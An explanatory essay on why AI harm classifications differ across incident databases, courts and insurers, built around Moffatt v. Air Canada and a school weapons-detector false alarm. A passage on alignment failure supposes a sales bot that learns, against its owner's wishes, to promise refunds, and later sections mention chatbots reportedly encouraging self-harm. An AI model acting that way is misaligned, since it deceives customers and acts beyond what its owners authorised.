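# Why AI harm classifications disagree across incident databases, law and insurance

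## What a database record, a lawsuit and an insurance claim each count

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. Public databases collect reports of such events, courts hear lawsuits over some of them, and insurers pay for the losses their policies cover. Lawmakers in the European Union and some US states have recently added reporting duties. The resulting figures differ partly because each institution misses events that the others catch, and partly because the institutions apply different tests, so they can disagree about a single event even when they agree on the facts.

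*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, is one such event. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the airline's reduced bereavement fare. The site's chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the discount on 17 November, and spent the next three months emailing the airline. An Air Canada representative eventually conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot, but the airline did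 not issue a refund.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the dispute to the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners LLP notes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone untrue information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

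Two public databases hold the case. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 639* is a single record dated 11 November 2022, with six news reports attached and a machine-assigned label of misinformation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on the news. Its entry, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), is dated 15 February 2024 and labelled as economic or property harm and reputational harm. The tribunal has one file and one finding of liability.

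An insurer might have no record of the Air Canada loss. Armilla, a start-up, sells AI cover that insurers at Lloyd's of London underwrite. According to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that the company reposted, Armilla's policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, but not if it had only made a mistake.

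### What each system is for

The databases exist so that people can learn from failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) states the goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur, and names the CVE program, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as one inspiration. The OECD also wants evidence for policy. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, describe policymakers and organisations learning from harms elsewhere in the world. An unproven report is still useful for learning, and the AI Incident Database accepts allegations without ruling on them.

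A court decides who owes what to whom. A claimant needs a cause of action, which is a set of elements that entitle the claimant to a remedy if proved. Rivers listed five for negligent misrepresentation: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting damage. Moffatt had to show that these were more likely than not. Moffatt had never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers applied it because it fitted the complaint. The elements did not include how the chatbot came to produce the wrong answer, and the tribunal heard no evidence about it.

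Insurers price losses in advance and pay for those the contract covers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six criteria for insurability, three of which are that losses are accidental, can be estimated and do not all happen at once. Insurers need a history of claims to estimate losses, and for AI that history is short, so they have a reason to look at other people's records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating insurance risk as one use of incident data. Counts that editors compiled to help people learn from incidents can therefore affect premiums, and mismatched definitions can then cost money.

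The three systems also get their information from different sources. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to do with it. The OECD's monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a company that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and uses language models to sort them, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Both depend on somebody making the event public. A court depends on the parties for evidence. Moffatt produced a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada relied on contract terms without producing them and offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way. Insurers get information from companies that apply for cover or make claims, and most of that information stays private.

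Taxes and litigants' fees fund the courts, policyholders' premiums fund the insurers, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database has less money. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs, and appeals for donations and for sponsorship from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. Sponsors get, among other things, "direct input into the development of the database". McGregor openly acknowledges that these companies have a commercial interest in incidents being visible. That is a reason to watch the inclusion rules, though there is no sign that sponsorship has changed them.

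### Four choices

Anyone designing a scheme for recording harm has to decide which events to include, what counts as a single event, which category to put it in and how to measure its severity. They make some of these decisions by default.

Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* tells editors deciding whether to admit an incident to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. It also advises that a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually not an incident. Reliance was also an element of Moffatt's legal claim, so the database and the tribunal agree on this point. The insurance equivalent of the admission test is the coverage trigger, the event that a policy requires before the insurer must respond. Armilla's example is a chatbot whose answers were correct 95 per cent of the time at first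 and only 85 per cent later. Such a decline has to be measured across thousands of conversations, so a single passenger's bad experience cannot establish it. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that AI insurance could in theory have covered Air Canada's costs. Under Armilla's terms, that would depend on figures for the chatbot's accuracy over time, which Air Canada has not published.

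A more traditional policy might have paid out. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews reports that Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, thinks some wrong chatbot outputs may fall under errors and omissions cover, which pays for liability from faulty professional work.

The two database entries suggest this was an AI incident, but it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves open whether it used AI or followed fixed rules. An Air Canada spokesperson told the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine* that the company developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, and the magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* concludes that it was not AI-driven. The spokesperson's statement doesn't establish that, since older chatbots can use machine learning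 to match a question to a stock answer. Rivers didn't need to resolve the question because the airline's liability was the same whether the words came from a chatbot or a static page.

Schemes also differ on harm that has not happened. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not yet done harm, and a near miss is an event that almost caused harm. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the day of the chatbot's reply and asked an employee how large the discount was. Suppose the employee had added that nobody could claim it after flying, and Moffatt had immediately booked the cheaper fare. The AI Incident Database could still record the event as an incident, because its definition includes near harm prevented by outside intervention. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classifies near misses as hazards, so the OECD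 would count a hazard and no incident. Moffatt would have had no damages to claim, and an insurer would have had no liability to pay.

The counting unit is harder to see because the Air Canada case looks like a single event, even though one wrong answer led to two ticket purchases on different days, and then to six press reports and one tribunal file. Other passengers may well have received the same answer and paid full fare without suing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether repeats of one failure make one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model spreads across many people. The editors of the AI Incident Database add a later lawsuit to the original event as another report. The OECD counts clusters of news articles, and under its current method it adds articles to a cluster for only four days. It warns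 that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

The date a database records depends on what it counts. One database uses the day of the chatbot's reply, and the other uses the day after the ruling, fifteen months later. A chart of incidents per year would therefore put the same wrong answer in 2022 or 2024, depending on the database.

Harm categories disagree less than their labels suggest. "Misinformation" describes the chatbot's output, "economic harm" what Moffatt lost, "negligent misrepresentation" what Air Canada did wrong, and "errors and omissions" the insurance contract that might pay. All four can apply to the same case. The mistake is to count cases under one label and treat the result as a count of another. Andrews reports that Coalition found chatbots in 5 per cent of the web privacy claims it studied, but those claimants alleged that chatbot providers had intercepted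 their conversations, not that a chatbot had given a wrong answer. A count of chatbot claims at that insurer and a count of chatbot errors in a database could therefore both rise without sharing a single event.

Insurers divide losses by who bears them. A first-party loss falls on the insured company, and a third-party loss falls on someone to whom the company is liable. Moffatt's overpayment was a third-party loss. Air Canada's staff time and the cost of correcting the chatbot were first-party losses, and neither the tribunal nor the databases gave an amount for them.

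No label in any of these records would identify an alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues an aim or takes an action that its developers or users did not intend or authorise. The term excludes misuse by a person and a plain lack of competence. Air Canada's chatbot looks like a case of plain lack of competence, or perhaps just an out-of-date script. If a sales bot had instead learned, against its owner's wishes, to promise refunds because promises close sales, the passenger would have lost the same amount, and the tribunal could have reached the same finding in nearly the same words. The AI Incident Database's record has a field for intent, with the entry "unintentional", but an ordinary bug gets that entry too.

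Measures of severity differ even though there is an official figure. Moffatt claimed C$880 and Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages. That award contains two ten-dollar errors, both against Moffatt. The two ticket prices in the decision, C$794.98 and C$845.38, add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36. The other error is in the reduced price of the outbound flight. With correct addition, the damages would be C$670.88. The Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database attaches to its record gives the overpayment as about $483 in US dollars, and National Magazine repeats "$483" for its Canadian readers without naming the currency. Researchers at MIT use a language model to score the database's incidents for severity across ten categories of harm. An insurer would measure severity by the amount it paid, which here would very probably be nothing, because a large company normally bears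 the first part of any loss itself and C$812 would fall well within that part.

Some of these differences follow from the different purposes of the three systems, and others are errors. A database for learning has good reason to keep near misses and a court has none, so their totals will differ however carefully each is compiled. The wrong sums and the missing currency are errors that anyone who checks can correct. Listing the chatbot alongside Air Canada as a developer and deployer of the AI system in Incident 639 is also an error under the guide's current rules, and it comes close to the argument that Rivers rejected. Whether the chatbot used AI or only followed a script is an open factual question, which Air Canada could settle but has not. If it only followed a script, both databases contain one AI incident too many, but the finding of liability is unaffected.

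## How incident databases admit and label events

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters an event must pass to enter an incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, and that record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and decide that the event is within its scope. Only this last decision is an admission test. In every database that relies on the news, the earlier filters favour sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims over slow harm spread across many people.

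A 2025 false alarm at a high school near Baltimore easily passed these filters. An AI weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI harms to children, uses the case as a worked example. A news report of the incident would enter each of the three main public databases through a different process.

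### Human editors at the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors to submit articles. Its submission form asks for a report's web address, title, author, date and full text. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84 per cent of them from 123 named contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they come across, though some run searches or keyword alerts. The reading habits of a fairly small group therefore influence which articles the editors see.

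An editor first searches for an existing record of the same event. The editor stores the article as evidence, called a "report", and writes a separate short account of the event, which is the incident. The database defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Atherton and McGregor turn this definition into five questions. Is there a specific event? Does the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if the model is unknown? Did the system help cause the event? Was anyone harmed or nearly harmed? Does at least one source support the essential facts?

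The false alarm meets all five criteria. The kind of system is named, a student was handcuffed, and there is little reason to think police would have come without the alert. The editor would date the incident by the day it happened and describe it in about 500 characters, adding "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are unproven.

Editors exclude other reports for failing a single criterion. If a company's AI programme leaks staff data because of ordinary access controls, they leave it out because AI was the programme's purpose but played no part in the leak. They also leave out a chatbot outage, even if thousands of users complain, unless someone documents a serious consequence such as interrupted emergency care. A legal citation invented by a chatbot counts as a product error in a private draft but becomes an incident if a lawyer files it in court. The threshold for harm is otherwise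 low enough that an unjustified account suspension can meet it.

For near harm, the editors strictly require an outside intervention. They record an incident if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Although this keeps out cases in which the system's own safeguard worked, it prevents anyone from using the database to find out how often such safeguards are needed.

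### Automated sorting at the OECD

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws its events from news articles and doesn't require submissions. Its supplier, Event Registry, groups articles about the same happening into an event, and the monitor retrieves events tagged with concepts such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. According to the OECD, a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events based on a summary.

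The models then classify the full text of each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o first labels the Baltimore case an incident but the models label two out of three articles as hazards, the case becomes a hazard. This vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because newspapers often reprint the same agency story and the same models classify every version.

A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, harm type and severity from three articles, which the system picks by outlet ranking. Finally, the system finds the ten existing records whose summaries are closest to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong together. This check should keep some late articles from becoming separate records.

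The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for the monitor's daily output. One is around 10 incidents or hazards from about 1,000 AI-related events, and the other is an average of 30. Either way, the models reject at least 97 per cent of the events, so the result is very sensitive to small error rates. Wrongly accepting only 1 per cent of the unrelated events would add about ten false records a day. The page gives no error rate. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor admits some reports that describe no single incident, including trend stories and accounts of possible vulnerabilities.

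The models apply a definition that covers any event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. These are harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

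Perset and Aranda interpret the list broadly, although it looks narrower than the AIID's definition. They put psychological harm under health, a company's financial losses under property, and hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights. Harm to an election counts as disrupted infrastructure in countries that treat elections as infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere. The same kind of event can therefore fall under different headings in different countries even when nobody disputes the facts.

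The monitor displays both incidents and hazards but lets users filter out the hazards, so its charts can look quite different depending on whether hazards are included.

### AIAAIC and the borderline cases

The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, which also accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must also amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that "causes or potentially causes harm". The other two databases also rely on public information, but their definitions don't require an event to become public.

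The AIAAIC repository's name covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so its editors have less reason to determine whether Air Canada's chatbot used machine learning or followed a script. The name also covers controversies, which the incident definition does not explain. This category may include slow-moving harm, which the word "sudden" would otherwise exclude. The repository's records give less precise dates than the AIID's. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 conference poster comparing the two, lists a beginning and an ending date for the AIID but only a year for AIAAIC.

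The table below applies each database's rules to some borderline events. The AIAAIC column follows from the wording of its incident definition alone.

| Event | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker cuts the power before a faulty robot hits anyone | Incident | Hazard | Incident, if it becomes public |
| The robot detects the fault and shuts itself down | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Incident, if it becomes public and causes disruption |
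| Researchers show that altering a stop sign fools an AI model | Issue | Hazard | Probably not an incident |
| A developer trains a model on copyrighted work in breach of the law | Not an incident on that ground alone | Incident | Depends on whether it counts as a sudden loss |

In the first two rows, moving the off switch from the worker's hand to the robot's software changes the AIID's classification but not the OECD's. In the last row, a lawsuit over training data could be an incident for the OECD but fall outside the AIID's scope. Perset and Aranda give copyright infringement in training as an example of harm that occurs before deployment, while Atherton and McGregor warn editors against recording an event merely because someone collected data for AI training.

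### One record or many

In 2022, the AIID added a category for risks without an event, after reports that failed the incident test had piled up in the editors' queue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called these risks "issues" and compared them to vulnerabilities in computer security. One example was an article about a Chinese AI "prosecutor", which described harm that had not happened yet. Another was a warning about deepfakes in online relationships, which had no specific case. In the third, altered stop signs had fooled a model, but nobody had exploited the weakness.

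They introduced "variants" at the same time because they expected generative AI to produce incidents faster than editors could write them up. A variant is a further event that involves the same AI system as an incident already in the database and has similar causes and harm. Collecting variants would also give developers large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which they could use for safety tests.

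Under these rules, the AIID counts episodes that its editors judge worth a separate record. If the weapons detector flagged another student's snack at another school, that would normally be a variant of the Baltimore case. But if the news report did not name the system, the editors could not show that it was the same one. Atherton and McGregor advise them to link such cases as related incidents, so the database would count two incidents instead of one with a variant. Editors may also open a new record when merging events would hide differences in place, people or historical importance.

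The editors can record a coordinated disinformation campaign as one incident and also create a separate record for a single video from it, provided that somebody has documented the video independently. One article can support both records. The editors link the two, but anyone who adds up the records will still count some harm twice.

More often, a single record covers many victims. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The database counts the scandal as one incident, though it could as easily be counted as thousands, and nobody can say exactly when it started or ended. The same paper mentions a record of a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that covers more than a dozen fatal accidents.

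Mengesha and colleagues measured how far the number of incident records can differ from the number of harms. They used a language model to search the AIID for US conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two matching incidents for 2024, with one case of harm in each. For 2025 it found 12 and estimated that they contained between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three were composite stories, and three were reports of safety tests. The current rules would presumably exclude the safety tests if the harmful answers appeared only during testing.

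### Labels for causes and labels for harms

Once an event is in the AI Incident Database (AIID), outside groups can label it. The database's *List of taxonomies* shows three sets of labels in use, none of them official, and leaves responsibility for each with its contributors. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the database hosts several sets on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. The sets also differ in subject, since some cover why an event happened and others what harm it did.

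The harm taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm into tangible and intangible. An observer can verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm, such as distress or a violation of rights, usually has no direct physical trace. Either kind counts as AI harm only if there is a victim and a link to what the AI did. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI did not cause the crash, so CSET does not count the crash as AI harm.

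For tangible harm, the taxonomy also records how close an event came to causing harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car injures a pedestrian, it is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the crossing is empty, it is an issue. CSET dropped these distinctions for intangible harm in the AIID because the reports rarely contain enough detail to support them.

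CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for viewers, and others would say it distressed the fans or the referee. The Baltimore student's treatment is easier to classify because it was probably a violation of civil liberties, which is an intangible harm. But CSET counts even scraped skin as tangible harm, so a graze from the handcuffs would add a tangible harm to the record.

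CSET's definition of AI also excludes rule-based and statistical software, so its taxonomy rejects some incidents that the database has admitted. For example, it rejects an incident involving a formula for estimating kidney function, even though hospitals had used the formula for decades and it did harm by underestimating the risk to Black patients.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy deals with causes. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and they mark each answer as "known" or "potential". For the Baltimore case, the goal would be known because any news report would state it, but the technology and the technical fault would probably be educated guesses. GMF is of little use for incidents in which nothing malfunctioned, such as a fraud committed with a deepfake that worked as its maker intended.

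Researchers at MIT built the third set to classify risks, and others later applied it to incidents. Its causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven broad domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and more than 20 subdomains.

Sidhu and colleagues treat the domains as labels for harm, but Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, treats them as types of risk and points out that they have no category for physical injury or financial loss. Mylius has the better case, because "malicious use" describes how harm comes about and "misinformation" describes an output that may or may not harm anyone. A count by domain therefore mixes causes with effects.

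The difference between causes and harms matters most when the same harm has opposite causes. Suppose a classmate had used a cloned voice to report a gun, and police had handcuffed the same student. CSET's harm labels could be the same as for the false alarm, but in the MIT causal taxonomy the responsible entity would change from AI to human and the intent from unintentional to intentional. The two events belong together in a count of how often AI leads to wrongful detention, but not in a study of how to fix weapons detectors.

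By 2024 annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of the AIID's roughly 750 incidents and GMF to 188. Any comparison across the whole database therefore has to use machine labels, which come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Mylius built its classifier, which sends each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The model first summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the MIT labels. It then scores the severity of those harms in ten categories adapted from CSET. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the scale as 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Scores are only comparable within a category, so a 4 for privacy does not equal a 4 for physical harm.

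Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The second step uses only a structured list of harms, which should make the scores less sensitive to a journalist's tone. However, a harm that the model misses in the first step never receives a score.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Calling a label reliable can mean that two people who read the same reports choose it (agreement), that a model chooses it every time it reads the same report (consistency), or that it matches what happened (correctness). Agreement and consistency do not guarantee correctness. Two coders who read the press coverage of the Air Canada case would probably agree that it involved AI, but both might be wrong.

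The best published figures on agreement come from Jiao and colleagues, who collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Each incident could receive one category for harm to the child, one for harm to wider society, and one primary "failure mode", the most immediate reason for the harm. To test the scheme, two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing any of them.

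The study measures agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Alpha is calculated as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is at chance level. The coders scored 0.73 on harm categories and 0.67 on failure modes. If the categories are unordered, they disagreed about 27 per cent as often as chance would predict on harms and 33 per cent as often on failure modes. By convention, scores above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every result that depends on failure modes as provisional.

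The lowest score was for a yes-or-no flag marking cases where the reports could not confirm that harm had fully occurred, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar chance-corrected measure) of 0.58. This flag is closely related to the distinction between an incident and a hazard. If trained coders with a shared codebook struggle to agree on it, some of the difference between databases must come from judgement calls as well as definitions.

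Some of the study's findings are more reliable than the overall agreement scores suggest. The coders had most trouble distinguishing violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. The first two categories belong to a broad family of deployment failures and the other two to a family of misuse, and confusing two categories in the same family doesn't change the family's total. The finding that 779 of the 1,331 incidents were deployment failures is therefore more reliable than the finding that 398 were violations of contextual norms. How much more reliable is unclear, because the study gives no separate agreement score for the families.

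Careful coders can reasonably classify the same incident differently. Jiao and colleagues put the Baltimore case under loss of autonomy because the student had no bodily injury. They put a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot under physical harm because they coded the outcome, and they used the failure mode to reflect the psychological part. A researcher counting psychological harms in their data would miss that death. The two coders resolved their disagreements by discussion, so every incident has a single label, but this does not show that another pair would have chosen the same one.

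CSET also has two annotators label each incident independently, followed by peer review and random checks, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. *Lessons for Editors* concludes that better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate variation between annotators, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differ.

The evidence on machine labels is more limited. Mylius compared some of the tool's severity scores with a human reader's. In roughly 20 per cent of incidents, a score was off by one or two points, and two points is half the distance from negligible to catastrophic. Some other incidents showed much wider disagreement, so the remaining 80 per cent did not all match. Mylius calls these checks preliminary and does not say how many incidents they covered. Errors were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that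 depend on numbers, which fits CSET's experience with intangible harm.

These spot checks compare a model's scores with a person's and treat the person's as correct, though a second person might have scored differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository has since said that the tool's labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts' labels agree with each other, and that an article will follow. If those experts agree about as well as Jiao and colleagues' coders did, many labels would still be in dispute.

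Neither account reports whether the tool gives the same labels when it classifies an incident twice. This test is easy to run and fairly important, because in 2025 the tool used whichever version of Claude Sonnet was the latest. Unless the researchers reprocess every incident after each update, an apparent trend in severity could come from a change of model.

The OECD has published accuracy figures only for the classifier it used before November 2024. According to its *Event Registry data* note, that classifier scored 90 per cent at detecting incidents on the F1 measure, which combines false alarms and misses, and 57 per cent at choosing among seven types of harm. Researchers who downloaded the older labels therefore have a much better record of whether an incident took place than of what kind of harm it did. The OECD is now relabelling its older records with the newer language models. Until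 it finishes, a change in the mix of harms around November 2024 may reflect the new method.

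## How courts sort AI harms into causes of action

A plaintiff labels the harm at the start of a lawsuit by choosing one or more causes of action, whereas the editors of an incident database label an event after admitting it. The court then checks the facts against the elements of each cause of action. A plaintiff who cannot prove every element of a claim loses that claim, even if everyone agrees that an AI system did serious harm.

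Most of these causes of action are much older than AI. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court relied on ordinary defamation precedents when she let the case proceed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She did so even though she wrote that the dispute opened "a new frontier for defamation law".

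The defendant is always a person or an organisation, because US tort law (the law of civil wrongs) does not treat an AI system as a legal person. A jury may have to divide the blame among the developer, the company that deployed the system, the user and the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses the example of an injury worth $100,000. If the jury finds the victim 10 per cent at fault, the victim recovers $90,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence, which Maryland and a few other states still apply. Damages are therefore a poor measure of an injury's severity.

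### What a plaintiff has to prove

The table gives the main US claims in simplified form. The exact elements vary by state and statute.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | AI harms it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and foreseeably caused actual damage | Near misses, and harm that nobody could have foreseen |
| Product liability | A defective product caused injury or damaged property | Purely financial loss, and harm from services |
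| Defamation | The defendant was at fault in telling someone else a damaging falsehood about the plaintiff | Falsehoods about nobody in particular, or that only the plaintiff saw |
| Discrimination | Unequal treatment, or under some statutes unequal results, linked to a protected trait such as race or age | Bias against groups without legal protection |
| Consumer protection | A business used deceptive or unfair practices | Harm from a system that worked as advertised |
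| Privacy | The defendant collected, used or disclosed personal data without the required notice or consent | Sensitive guesses based on lawfully collected data |
| Copyright | The defendant copied protected work without permission | Imitation of an artist's style, and loss of work to AI |

Negligence is the broadest of these claims, but its duty and foreseeability requirements exclude many harms. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anyone. The AIID's editors could include the same event without deciding either question.

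Foreseeability can also be hard to establish for alignment failures, because developers may not have foreseen behaviour they never intended. A developer whose own tests had already revealed the behaviour would have a much weaker argument that it was unforeseeable.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability, a long-established rule that doesn't require proof of fault, as a workaround when complicated technology makes causation or foreseeability hard to establish. Product liability is often strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the three kinds of product defect in US law (faulty manufacture, faulty design, and inadequate instructions or warnings) and argues that courts need to adapt such rules to AI but do not need new ones. This argument is convincing for self-driving cars, which are plainly products and cause physical injuries, but less so for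 chatbots, because US courts have not settled whether software is a product. That question came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide.

### Filters before the merits

Many claims end before a court considers what the AI system did. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury to that particular person. State courts can have looser standing rules, but a negligence claim there still requires actual damage, so the near misses that the AIID records don't qualify.

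Other cases go to arbitration instead of court, because companies often require customers to agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator, who usually publishes nothing. Defendants based elsewhere may also argue that the court has no jurisdiction over them, which is a common problem with online services.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks. The court therefore never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to any harm. An incident database could record the same allegation as an incident caused by the algorithm.

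This protection became weaker in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because services will have to pay for long lawsuits that they should eventually win. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally hostile, and explains that the ruling makes Section 230 a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. As a side effect, more cases may last long enough for evidence about the algorithms to come out.

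It is unclear how much Section 230 protects the maker of a chatbot, because the chatbot writes its own answers. A Munich court faced a similar question under German law after Google's AI Overviews falsely tied two publishers to scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction, Techdirt reports.

Plaintiffs also need evidence, which the defendant usually has. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe how plaintiffs need information about a system to justify requesting information about it. They examined 24 proceedings in which a party asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused the request in 21 of them.

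In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett*, the defence could point to a similar program called FST. A court in an earlier case had ordered disclosure of FST's code, and an audit had found an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defence in *Pickett* would have had a much weaker case without that order.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, as adopted, explicitly counts software as a product and exempts only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

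The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. That would cover some alignment failures without proof of what the developer intended or foresaw. However, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence.

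The rules on evidence favor claimants far more than the US decisions on TrueAllele do. If a defendant fails to comply with an order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and state that claimants can benefit from this rule without explaining how an AI system works.

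But the directive covers a narrow range of harm. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes.

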